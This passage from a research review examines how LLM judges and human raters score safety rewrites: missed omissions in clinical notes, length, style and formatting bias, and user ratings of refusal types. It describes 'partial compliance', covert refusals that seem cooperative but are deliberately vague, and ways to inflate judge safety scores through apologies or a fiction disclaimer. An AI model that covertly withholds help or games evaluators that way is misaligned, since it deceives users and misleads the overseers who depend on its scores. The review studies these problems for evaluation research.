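Paired discrimination is a lenient test because it compares each flawed note with an intact version, which is available only in experiments. Normally a judge receives one note and must decide whether to flag it. The best design flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the intact ones.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, of which 200 lack an important fact. At those rates, the judge flags about 17 of the 200 and 52 of the other 800. A doctor who rereads all 69 flagged notes finds 17 omissions, while 69 notes picked at random would contain about 14. The other 183 incomplete notes pass. The difference between the two rates is also small enough that it could be noise.

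Moving the cut-off for a flag doesn't solve this. The eight designs had AUCs between 0.503 and 0.575. AUC covers all cut-offs and is the chance that a judge scores a random intact note above a random flawed one. The two yes/no judges that looked for gaps flagged over 40 percent of the incomplete notes, but also nearly a third of the intact ones.

All of these figures come from one family of GPT models. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model and still found a gap, with the better design scoring 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions. Gemini did clearly better than GPT on single notes, detecting 19 to 21 percent of the omissions over three runs, with false alarms between 0.9 and 3.6 percent. In the clinic example, that would mean about 40 correct flags and 17 false ones, which is worth a doctor's time even though 160 incomplete notes would go unflagged. The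 improvement may come from reasoning rather than the model family, because the Gemini model couldn't run with its reasoning switched off and the GPT model ran without any.

The best GPT design also did better on real notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 29.9 percent of 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8 percent of 174 notes that an earlier review had cleared. Real notes tend to be incomplete in several places, so the judge may have reacted to a combination of faults, whereas the experimental notes had only one each.

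### Five remedies that didn't work

The table of eight judges covers three of the remedies that Fox and colleagues tried. Telling the judge to look for gaps raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, but false alarms rose along with detection. Replacing the verdict with a score also added 0.05, but the judge flagged fewer notes both with and without omissions. Asking eight times and combining the answers added 0.04. All three together raised the judge's paired discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, but its flags were still not usable.

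The fourth remedy was rewording the prompt for the company's own judge, which included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the detection rate slightly, from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6 percent. The judge flagged 12.1 percent of intact notes with all three versions of the prompt. Anyone who writes a judge prompt could make the same replacement, but paired discrimination with it was only 0.556.

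Finally, they used GEPA, the prompt optimizer that Hu and colleagues used for their rewriter, to search for a better prompt. The main search started from the best of the eight judges, with 47 consultations held out for testing. On those consultations, the winning prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the variation between runs. With the new prompt, the judge caught 11 of 131 omissions, down from 17 with the original, at the same false-alarm rate.

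This last failure is less conclusive because the judge ran without reasoning and with a short answer limit throughout the searches. The best prompt from an earlier search told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but it had no room to do so. When it was given room, the same prompt restored some of its ability to detect deletions.

Reasoning also helped a judge with an ordinary prompt. On the same 47 consultations, it raised the paired discrimination of the single-score judge that looks for gaps from 0.570 to 0.670. Results on commissions improved too, so judges that reason may still give more weight to what an answer contains than to what it leaves out. Since many current models reason by default, the results from the eight designs probably understate how well a judge can perform today.

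### Why a gap is hard to find

Fox and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that an omission gives the judge no text to check. If a note contains an invented dose, the judge can search the transcript for support. To notice a missing allergy, it has to start with the transcript, work out what the note should contain and look for each item. Neither a stricter instruction nor seven more votes ensures that it will do this.

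*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. A reviewer who can always tell whether an item belongs on a list can find every wrong entry by checking each one. But to find a missing entry, the reviewer must first think of it. Unless they can go through every possible item or know how many there should be, they can't be sure the list is complete, though they may still notice a gap. The argument applies to people as much as to machines.

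In the experiment, a model reviewed a list of words with a given meaning. The list was correct, had two wrong words added, or had two right words removed. Two small open models caught 71 and 86 percent of the added words but named only 10 and 15 percent of the removed ones. A larger model named 38 percent of the removed words, but it proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct list.

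A model can miss a synonym because it doesn't know the word or because it overlooks it, so Chen and colleagues ran a second version that needed no vocabulary. GPT-5.1 saw all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule, such as whether a word has a double letter, and only had to scan them. It recovered 64 percent of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54 percent of the lists that were already correct. The 9-point difference is within the margin of error. For wrongly included words, the difference was 30 points, well outside the margin.

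A third explanation is that the attention mechanism used by most language models may make deletions hard to detect. Attention compares each piece of text with labels, called keys, that represent the other pieces, and deleted text has no key. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as the reason for some surprisingly poor results on a simple task. It removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed models the original and edited text together, and asked for the missing lines. It scored the answers with F1, which is 100 only if the model lists every missing line and nothing else.

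Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6. When the team inserted foreign lines instead, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Marking each missing line with a visible placeholder improved results by 35.7 percent on average. This fits the attention account, but the placeholders also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help under almost any explanation.

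Scores also depended heavily on the kind of text.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |

The two leading models found almost all of the missing numbers, so attention doesn't make gaps impossible to find. But many of the number sequences rose or fell in regular steps, which makes a missing number easier to spot. Code was much harder, and no model scored above 40.0 on it. The leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models, so it's unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

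### When there is no source to compare with

Judges of chatbot answers often see only a question and an answer, without a transcript or earlier version. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges under these conditions on answers to patients' medical questions. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out too much of what clinicians considered necessary. They tested three judge models with a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist written for each question.

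AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians using the judge to catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all answers.

Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges stricter. On one of the two datasets, the examples raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 caught with the three-point scale from 4 percent to 47 percent. They also raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.63, but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. Similarly, the remedies Fox and colleagues tried changed the number of flags much more than the judge's ability to tell good texts from bad.

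These low figures may also reflect disagreement about what a good answer should include. In the clinical notes, the missing fact was definite, but here the judge had to decide what was missing, and it often disagreed with the clinicians. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6 percent of cases. For one answer, the clinician faulted the lack of a warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge faulted the lack of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Many of the judge's incorrect flags concerned gaps that clinicians thought unimportant. A poor AUC in this study therefore reflects both omissions the judge overlooked and different standards for a complete answer. On the larger dataset, the reference labels also came partly from a model, GPT-4.1, which had checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria.

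### What carries over to safety rewrites

A safety rewrite always has an original, so an evaluator can make the judge's task easier or harder by showing or withholding it. Bei and colleagues show their judge both versions, much like giving a judge a transcript and a note. The helpfulness grader of Yuan and colleagues sees only the conversation, like the judges of medical answers. The clinical results suggest that access to the source is not enough for a judge to notice deleted facts, since all eight judges had the full transcript.

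The better scores on poems probably don't carry over to safety rewrites. A model can find a missing line of verse by comparing the two texts word for word, but a rewriter rephrases as well as deletes. In the landlord example, a judge would have to recognize that the rewrite keeps "the housing department lists code violations by address" in different words but omits the court index. Clinical notes are a better guide because they also restate their source in other words.

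Every deletion in the clinical pairs was an error, but a safety rewrite is supposed to leave some things out. A judge that notices a gap in a rewrite must also decide whether the policy required it, and a lenient judge can excuse almost any loss as caution. None of these experiments tested that decision.

Rewrites may be easier to judge in another respect, because they can lose a larger share of the content. Each clinical pair lacked one fact out of about 25 or more, while the landlord rewrite lost four of ten, and the substantive rewrites that Hu and colleagues audited were much shorter than the originals. Fu and colleagues found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and the best clinical judge did better on real notes, which had more gaps. A judge that overlooks one missing phone number might well notice that half the answer is gone. The clinical figures are best read as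 evidence about small losses. Such losses can still be serious, as when some of the audited rewrites dropped crisis lines.

None of these studies varied fluency. Fox and colleagues kept it roughly constant by rejecting notes that no longer read naturally, so smoother prose can't explain why their judges missed omissions. The experiments show that judges are insensitive to missing content, but not whether they also favor fluent text or whether fluency makes omissions harder to detect. The results still make fluency less necessary as an explanation, because a judge that gives a text the same score with and without a fact would miss the loss even if the rewrite read no better.

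## Experiments that change style or length and test whether LLM judges move

Fox and colleagues deleted facts and kept the prose natural, whereas the experiments in this section keep the facts and change only the style or length. If the score changes, the judge is giving weight to style or length. Since no content is missing, these experiments test mainly for rewarded fluency, not for insensitivity or masking.

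### Early evidence that style wins

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style over Substance*, had GPT-4 compare answers with different planted flaws and converted its choices into Elo ratings. Answers with minor factual errors scored 1206, while correct but short ones scored 1096. At that gap, an answer with errors would beat a short one in about 65 percent of comparisons. Style may not fully explain the preference, since a short answer can also contain less information.

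Feuer and colleagues then found in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that LLM judges gave style more weight than factuality and safety. If that still held, a rewrite could lose facts and still score well because of its good prose. But both studies used judges that developers have long since replaced.

### Three conflicting results on length

Researchers have studied length most because it is easy to measure. Three studies from 2026 tested for verbosity bias, a tendency of judges to favour longer answers, and reached different conclusions.

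Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges. They used MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers to the same question, and calculated how strongly each judge's verdicts correlated with the difference in length between the answers. The highest correlation was 0.0103, on a scale where 1 would mean that the verdict followed length perfectly.

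Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead created pairs to test length bias by having a model expand 50 answers without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The shorter texts averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer text minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, which allows a direct comparison.

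| Judge | Correlation of verdict with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer text (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured the longer text in one study and showed no bias in the other. The difference must come mostly from the tests, since the models were nominally the same.

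In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges they tested, but in the opposite direction. They used 500 questions from the existing CALM benchmark. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other, and GPT-4-Turbo padded one of them with redundant phrases. The judges had instructions to ignore length. The team also sent the original prompts twice and measured how many more verdicts changed with padding than on a plain repeat. They counted this difference as bias if its 95 percent interval lay entirely above 5 verdicts per 100.

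The next table shows how padding changed the padded answer's share of wins, in percentage points.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, rewarded padding in both better and worse answers. The five judges from 2026 penalised it, but this is obvious only when the better answer is padded. Without any padding, they already chose the better answer 94 to 98 percent of the time, so padding the worse answer could hardly lower its win rate. CALM pads only the worse answer, so all five look unbiased on its test.

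How newer judges have changed depends on the bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond chance, but at most 6% for any of the 2026 LLM judges. This position bias has almost disappeared in the 2026 judges, although Norman and colleagues still found a good deal of it in a few models, such as Qwen 3 8B.

### How far the measurements explain the disagreement

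The 21-judge study didn't hold content fixed when it measured correlation, so the longer answer in a pair may contain more facts or just more filler. Suppose the longer answer is more informative in 50 pairs and merely padded in another 50. A judge that picks the longer answer in the first group and the shorter one in the second shows about zero correlation between length and preference, even though it rejects every padded answer. The near-zero correlations are therefore compatible with judges that penalize padding.

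This doesn't account for Llama or the two Gemini models. A judge that favors filler should choose the longer answer in both groups, which would give a clearly positive correlation. One possible reason is that length matters mostly when the answers are otherwise similar. Soumik's pairs were equal in content by design, while most MT-Bench pairs differ in quality.

Lukassen and colleagues found some evidence for this in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30 percent of the verdicts that such a judge gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. Even so, the verdicts of a judge that favored filler would probably correlate somewhat with length. With 2,391 comparisons, chance typically produces correlations of around 0.02, so the differences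 among the 21 judges aren't meaningful, and it's a little odd that none came out higher.

The conflict between the two padding experiments is easier to explain, because their judges and padding differed. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and his basic prompt didn't tell them to ignore length. GPT-4o, the only judge in both experiments, was close to neutral in each. In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original.

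Claude's reversed bias in Soumik's experiment is also uncertain. Its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs. The score rose to +0.06 when the judge was prompted to reason step by step, and to +0.14 when the prompt added a scoring rubric and the judge saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's score also rose with the same changes, from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28. A developer who measures length bias with one prompt can't assume the result holds for another.

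Padding a text with redundant phrases makes it slower and duller to read, as well as longer. The penalty that Lukassen and colleagues call a bias may therefore partly be a sound judgement about clarity.

### Trimming costs more than padding gains

Safety rewriters often shorten answers, so trimming is at least as relevant as padding. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both, using LLM judges that scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. For answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, they compared the original with a version that added a few explanatory or transitional phrases and a version that said the same thing in fewer words. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the average score was 5.84 for the originals, 6.00 for the padded answers and 5.24 for the trimmed ones. Trimming lowered the average by 0.60 points, nearly four times as much as padding raised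 it.

Graduate students compared 250 of the length-edited answers with their originals to check that the edits had kept the content. A rating of 3 meant the two were equivalent, and lower ratings meant the edited answer was worse. The average ratings were 3.01 for factual consistency and 2.96 for completeness, and fewer than 5 percent of the completeness ratings were below 3. This supports interpreting the score changes as a bias. But Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 250 answers were padded and how many were trimmed, so the trimmed answers may have lost a little content.

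They also tested six other kinds of surface change, such as emotional wording or a note about what earlier reviewers thought. Across seven judges, changes meant to lower the score did so by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while those meant to raise it added at most 0.24. These judges seem to penalize unattractive presentation more than they reward attractive presentation. If this holds for fluency, repairing clumsy prose might raise a rewrite's score more than polishing good prose would.

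Xu and colleagues then examined the hidden states of three open models as they judged. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. The team compared the hidden states for an answer with and without a surface change, and found that each kind of change tended to shift the hidden state in its own direction.

The researchers tested whether this shift in the judge's hidden state affects the score for three kinds of score-lowering change, including a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer. Adding the shift to the hidden state for an unaltered answer lowered the score. Subtracting it from the hidden state for an altered answer returned the score nearly to its original level. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The effect of presentation on the score is thus separate enough from the effect of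 content that researchers can partly cancel it.

A simple detector based on these directions could also predict which answers the judge would mark down unfairly. On three benchmarks not used in its training, it reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The detector works only for models whose internals are accessible, which excludes most commercial judges.

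### Clarity, formatting and tone

The unpadded CALM pairs also test fluency directly. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to each question, with instructions to make them equally correct and complete and about equally long, but to make one less clear and coherent. In one pair about the price of a pen, the clear answer explains the subtraction in plain sentences, while the other gives the same steps in rambling slang. The 2026 LLM judges preferred the clear version 94 to 98 percent of the time. Their instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not clarity.

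This is good evidence that fluency decides the verdict when the content is equal. The verdict may still be right, since clarity is useful in itself. Evaluating safety rewrites also requires knowing how many missing facts a judge will accept in exchange for clarity, which can't be measured with pairs that have equal content.

Formatting can have a similar effect. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. He scored the preference for markdown the same way as the preference for length, with each version appearing first in half the comparisons. Four judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, the four judges chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time. The human sample is tiny, and Soumik was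 one of the annotators.

The preference was strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions, where headings and lists may help readers, and weakest for creative writing. Anyone testing a rewriter should watch for this, because turning a bulleted answer into paragraphs could lower its score even if no facts are lost, and adding bullets could raise it.

Emotional tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, keeping the conclusion and roughly the same length. When the better answer had such a tone, its win rate fell by 55 to 77 percentage points with the 2026 LLM judges. Some of this drop may be due to lost clarity, since an angry explanation of a sum is also harder to follow.

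In the tests by Xu and colleagues, however, similar emotional rewriting lowered an answer's score by only 0.07 points when Llama-3.1-8B scored it alone. The models differ, but the task probably matters too. A judge choosing between two equally correct answers can decide on a small difference in style, but that difference may be too small to change a whole-number score. A study that reports only which version a judge prefers can therefore make a slight stylistic advantage look large.

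### Polished weak ideas against plain strong ones

All these tests were meant to keep the content the same. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both style and substance. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding confident claims or a grand vision. Others added substance, removed it or introduced a flaw in the reasoning, and a few combined weak substance with persuasive wording.

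Their measure of style bias compares each restyled idea with a neutral paraphrase. The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but that term cancels, leaving

style bias = average of |score of restyled idea − score of paraphrased idea|.

The scores from four general-purpose judges changed by an average of 0.566 points. This average uses absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether polish raised or lowered the scores, and random variation in scoring increases it. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185 points, but some of that change is appropriate because style affects clarity.

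In comparisons that tested whether the judges could recognize substance, they scored the stronger of two versions higher 50.4 percent of the time. When the strong idea was worded plainly and the weak one persuasively, they scored the strong one higher 55.4 percent of the time. Ties count as failures here, unlike in paired discrimination, so 50 percent is not the chance level.

The second figure was slightly higher than the first, but it should have been lower if polish had hidden the weaknesses. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different kinds of pairs and some of the weak versions in the first set also kept their persuasive wording. Still, the judges' errors seem to come more from failing to recognize substance than from favoring style. In the clinical notes, judges also overlooked missing facts even though the prose was no better.

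The judges behind these averages also differed widely. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the plain strong idea above the polished weak one 94 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 1 percent of the time. A developer who picks a judge without testing it could end up with one that rarely scores the strong idea higher.

Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference. A trained helper model, which labelled the style of each idea and gave the judge instructions on what to disregard, raised the figures from 50.4 to 75.9 percent and from 55.4 to 89.9 percent. The judges became much better at recognizing substance, but the style bias measure fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, so their scores still varied with style almost as much as before.

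In a human check, about 93 percent of the sampled style-only versions kept the original substance, compared with 87.5 percent of the most heavily promotional versions. Some of the score changes for the most promotional versions may therefore reflect altered content.

### Wording that makes an answer look safer

A safety rewrite usually has to pass a safety check before anyone scores its usefulness, and wording can also affect the result of that check. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how apologetic or verbose phrasing affects 11 LLM judges that decide which of two content sources is safer. Apologetic language alone could skew a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant than smaller ones. Combining several judges' verdicts helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to phrasing.

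Apologies that raise safety scores could distort a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 that deserves a safety score of 0.5 should earn 0.40. If an apology raises the safety score to 0.9, the same content earns 0.72. A model trained on such rewards may learn to apologize instead of learning what to leave out.

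An editor can also make an answer seem safer without removing anything. In a case from May 2026, an editor only added a note that the answer was fiction. That edit has no collateral loss, so it would get a full score for content retention. But if the policy forbids the content itself, the answer is no safer than before, and a safety judge that accepts the note would wrongly pass it.

### Which rewrites length bias helps

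Edits can shorten or lengthen an answer, so the same length bias can help one rewrite and hurt another. In the earlier worked case, a gain in fluency exactly cancelled the loss of content. Now suppose the rewrite also makes the answer 40 percent shorter or longer, and the judge's length weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. The table shows the total score change.

| Rewrite with the same loss of content | Judge rewards length | Judge penalises length |
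|---|---|---|
| 40% shorter | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 40% longer | +0.20 | −0.20 |

A judge that favours long answers lowers the score of a shorter rewrite. This penalty makes lost content more visible in the score, but it would be just as large if the editor had cut only filler. A bias toward long answers therefore can't by itself explain high scores for rewrites much shorter than their originals, such as those Hu and colleagues audited. The same bias raises the score of a rewrite that replaces facts with general advice and ends up longer.

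The direction of the effect also depends on what the judge compares the rewrite with. The refusals in that audit were far shorter than the original answers, so a preference for length would count against them. The same preference would favour a refusal over a one-line notice, and padding the refusal with safety advice would increase its advantage.

The right-hand column may be more accurate for the newest judges, but the evidence covers only part of it. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases and didn't shorten any. A judge that penalises repetition may not penalise a long list of safety tips, since each tip adds something, and it may not reward cuts either. Llama-3.1-8B penalised trimming much more than it rewarded padding, so a single length weight is too simple even for one model. Analysts with enough votes can adjust for length statistically, but someone evaluating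 a rewriter first needs to know whether its edits lengthen or shorten answers and how the chosen judge scores those changes.

### Truncated answers and clean deletions

Soumik also tested whether judges detect that a large part of an answer is missing. He took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to roughly 40 percent of its length. Each judge received the full and truncated answers together and had to choose one.

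| Judge | Complete answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 |

For Llama and the Gemini models, a preference for longer text could produce this result. That is less likely for Claude and GPT-4o, which didn't favour the longer text in the padding test with the same prompt. They probably favoured the full answer because it was more complete.

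These accuracies are far higher than the 0.50 to 0.63 that Fox and colleagues found for deleted facts in clinical notes, but the two results don't contradict each other. The truncated answers had lost more than half their text, while each clinical note had lost a single fact. An answer that stops early may also leave an explanation unfinished, whereas the clinical notes still read naturally. Soumik's judges could also see the missing passages in the other answer. The clinical judges scored each note separately and had to work out from a transcript what it should have contained.

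No experiment has varied these three differences one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. But a typical safety rewrite, like the clinical notes, has a proper ending and no obvious gap, so a judge that reliably rejects truncated answers could still give it a high score.

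## How human raters judge softened and rewritten answers

Developers often check an LLM judge against human ratings, assuming that people notice what the judge misses. In the IBM study *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had participants rate each safety rewrite twice, first by itself and then beside the original answer.

### Rewrites alone and beside the original

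A small language model wrote the rewrites from the user's question, the original answer and the kind of harm to remove. The raters were 57 employees of one multinational company, most of whom had worked with AI but had never annotated text. In the first round, each rated six rewrites without seeing the originals, three for fairness and three for relevance. In the second round, they rated the same six beside the originals, along with six new pairs. They rated three of the new pairs for faithfulness, or how well the rewrite preserved the original's meaning, and the other three for what the team called competence, or how well the rewrite removed the harm.

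Raters also chose between the original and the rewrite, and picked the rewrite 66.8 percent of the time. The share was 88 percent on fairness, 66 on competence and 63 on relevance. On faithfulness it was 51 percent, statistically no different from chance.

The last figure is a share of raters' choices, not a measure of how much of the original meaning the rewrites kept. An original answer is always perfectly faithful to itself, so a rater who took the criterion literally could never have picked the rewrite. One participant told the interviewers that faithfulness overlapped with their idea of relevance, so many raters were probably choosing the answer they thought better overall. Each criterion also had its own three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap between 88 and 51 percent.

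Results for individual questions varied enormously.

| Question to the chatbot | Original answer | Rewrite | Chose the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do when your moral values differ from your parents' | Dismiss their inferior values | Talk, so that both sides feel heard | 98% |
| Whether you may kill lions on safari | Yes, then "just kidding" | Only if necessary, with a legal warning | 90% |
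| Experiences with "non-CIS individuals" | A stereotype about oversensitivity | Vague remarks about feeling threatened | 70% |
| The cheapest place to buy paperbacks | Try a garage sale, and an insult | Paper books remain popular | 37% |
| Where you would least expect a replica of your country's flag | A polite refusal | Advice on staffing busy shifts | 9% |

Raters noticed when a rewrite had nothing to do with the question, as in the flag example. The paperback example is closer to the landlord one, because the rewrite removed the only useful tip along with the insult. Most raters preferred the original, but 37 percent chose the rewrite with both texts in front of them. They may have missed that the tip was gone or cared more about the insult, and their choice alone doesn't show which.

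In interviews, participants often objected to rewrites that were too general. When the question was which of two universities was more prestigious, several preferred the biased original because it at least gave an answer. Many wanted the rewriter to change only the harmful words.

### Lower scores on the second look

Raters scored the six repeated rewrites lower once they could see the originals. The drop was statistically significant, but Candello and colleagues don't report its size and describe the scores as mostly stable. They suggest that seeing the original made raters more critical.

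If a missing fact is hard to notice without the original, scores should fall when raters see the original, as they did here. Some participants said the comparison showed them edits that were generic or had changed the meaning. But everyone rated the rewrites first without the original and then beside it, so rereading alone might have lowered the scores. To rule that out, the study would have needed a different order or a group that rated the rewrites twice without the originals.

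No one counted the facts in either version, so the drop can't be compared with the amount of content lost. Other differences between the texts could also explain it. For example, a rater who sees a livelier original may mark the rewrite down for dullness even if it kept every fact.

### Clumsy rewrites and well-organised ones

The IBM rewrites were badly written. One contains a garbled "shouldn't" and ends in half-finished clauses, and several others are hard to follow. Participants said that typos and punctuation errors made an answer seem less credible and less competent. The originals were often rude but mostly read well. People still preferred the rewrites, so fluency can't explain the 66.8 percent.

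The complaints about grammar suggest that people give fluency some weight. A better rewriter could lose the same facts without making the grammatical errors, and would probably score higher. The study had no such rewrites, so it can't show whether smooth prose would have made the losses harder to notice.

Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, compared two better-written sets of comments and corrections on short stories that portrayed disabled people in subtly demeaning ways. GPT-4o wrote one set. The researchers compiled the other from the work of many disabled annotators, using GPT-4o for first drafts and then editing by hand to keep the annotators' wording. Over 100 other disabled people then rated both sets.

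When judging individual sentences, the raters agreed with the AI and human comments about equally, including on the corrections. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9 percent chose the AI's, 23.4 percent chose the human one, and the rest had no preference. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to style and structure. The AI's comments were neutral and easy to skim, with bullet points in the analysis of each story, whereas the human comments were more political and written as short essays.

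Besides differing in style, the human set changed the stories more boldly, which a reader might reasonably dislike. Still, when people made an overall choice, as they do on public comparison sites, they favoured one set, even though ratings of the individual edits did not. A developer who collects only overall preferences about a rewriter could get a similar result and mistake it for better content.

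### Answers that are vague on purpose

A rewrite can also avoid harm by becoming vague. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how users react to this. They compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal:

- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal declines and gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
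- Partial compliance "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". It never mentions that it is holding anything back.

The emptiest partially compliant answers are covert refusals. The example in the instructions for writing such answers is a sentence about processes that "typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions". It sounds knowledgeable, but nobody could use it.

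GPT-4o wrote all five types of answer to 20 questions that look harmless but could serve a bad purpose. Each of 480 participants in the United States rated eight answers, giving 3,840 ratings. Before each question, they read a motive and imagined having it. For a question about preventing network intrusions, for instance, they might imagine being an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker looking for ways around the defences. Half the participants got full answers when the motive was good and refusals when it was bad, and the other half got the reverse.

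The table shows how far each kind of refusal differed from a full answer on scales from 1 to 7. Full answers scored about 5.4 for helpfulness.

| Kind of refusal | Seemed to comply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4.18 | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained | −3.39 | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
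| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did best on every measure. On helpfulness, raters placed it about three fifths of the way from a direct refusal to a full answer. That rating may be too generous, depending on how much information the vague answers contained, which the study didn't measure.

### Did raters miss the loss or accept it?

In the first column, raters judged the vague answers less compliant than the full ones, so they noticed something was lacking. The survey asked how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Partial compliance hides that decision by design, yet raters scored it at least as high as a refusal that explained its reasons. This suggests that they didn't realise why the vague answers were lacking, and many probably took them for honest but mediocre ones.

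Raters might instead have noticed the gaps and accepted them as sensible caution. If so, they should have been more forgiving when the imagined motive was malicious. The published regression coefficients allow a rough check. They can't be interpreted separately, because the model includes the motive, the kind of answer, and whether the refusal was justified, and the first two determine the third. But they can be combined to give the difference between a vague and a full answer under each motive.

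| Vague answer compared with full answer | Good motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.56 | −1.28 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −0.66 | −0.56 |

The penalty was only slightly smaller when the motive was malicious. In that case, raters considered the vague answer less ethically appropriate than the full one, so they don't seem to have approved of the caution. One reason may be that the questions were ordinary. A full explanation of how vaccines work is harmless even if the person asking plans to write a misleading speech about them. Participants were also only playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they kept to it.

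People most likely noticed part of the loss, disliked it, and still preferred the incomplete answer to an open refusal. That preference is reasonable even for someone who notices everything that is missing. But each person rated one answer at a time and never saw the full answer to the same question. They couldn't mark an answer down for missing details they didn't know about, so the 1.42-point penalty may understate how much they would have minded the loss had they known.

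Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the answers. These often ranked partial compliance last among the four kinds of refusal, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models favour vague answers more than people do. The results may differ because the two studies used different questions. On an ordinary question, a vague answer competes with a specific one. When a request seems dangerous, a reward model that has learned to favour refusals may score a plain "no" above both. Vagueness could therefore raise or lower a safety rewrite's score, depending on whether the reward model treats the request as dangerous.

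### Confident wording and errors that go unnoticed

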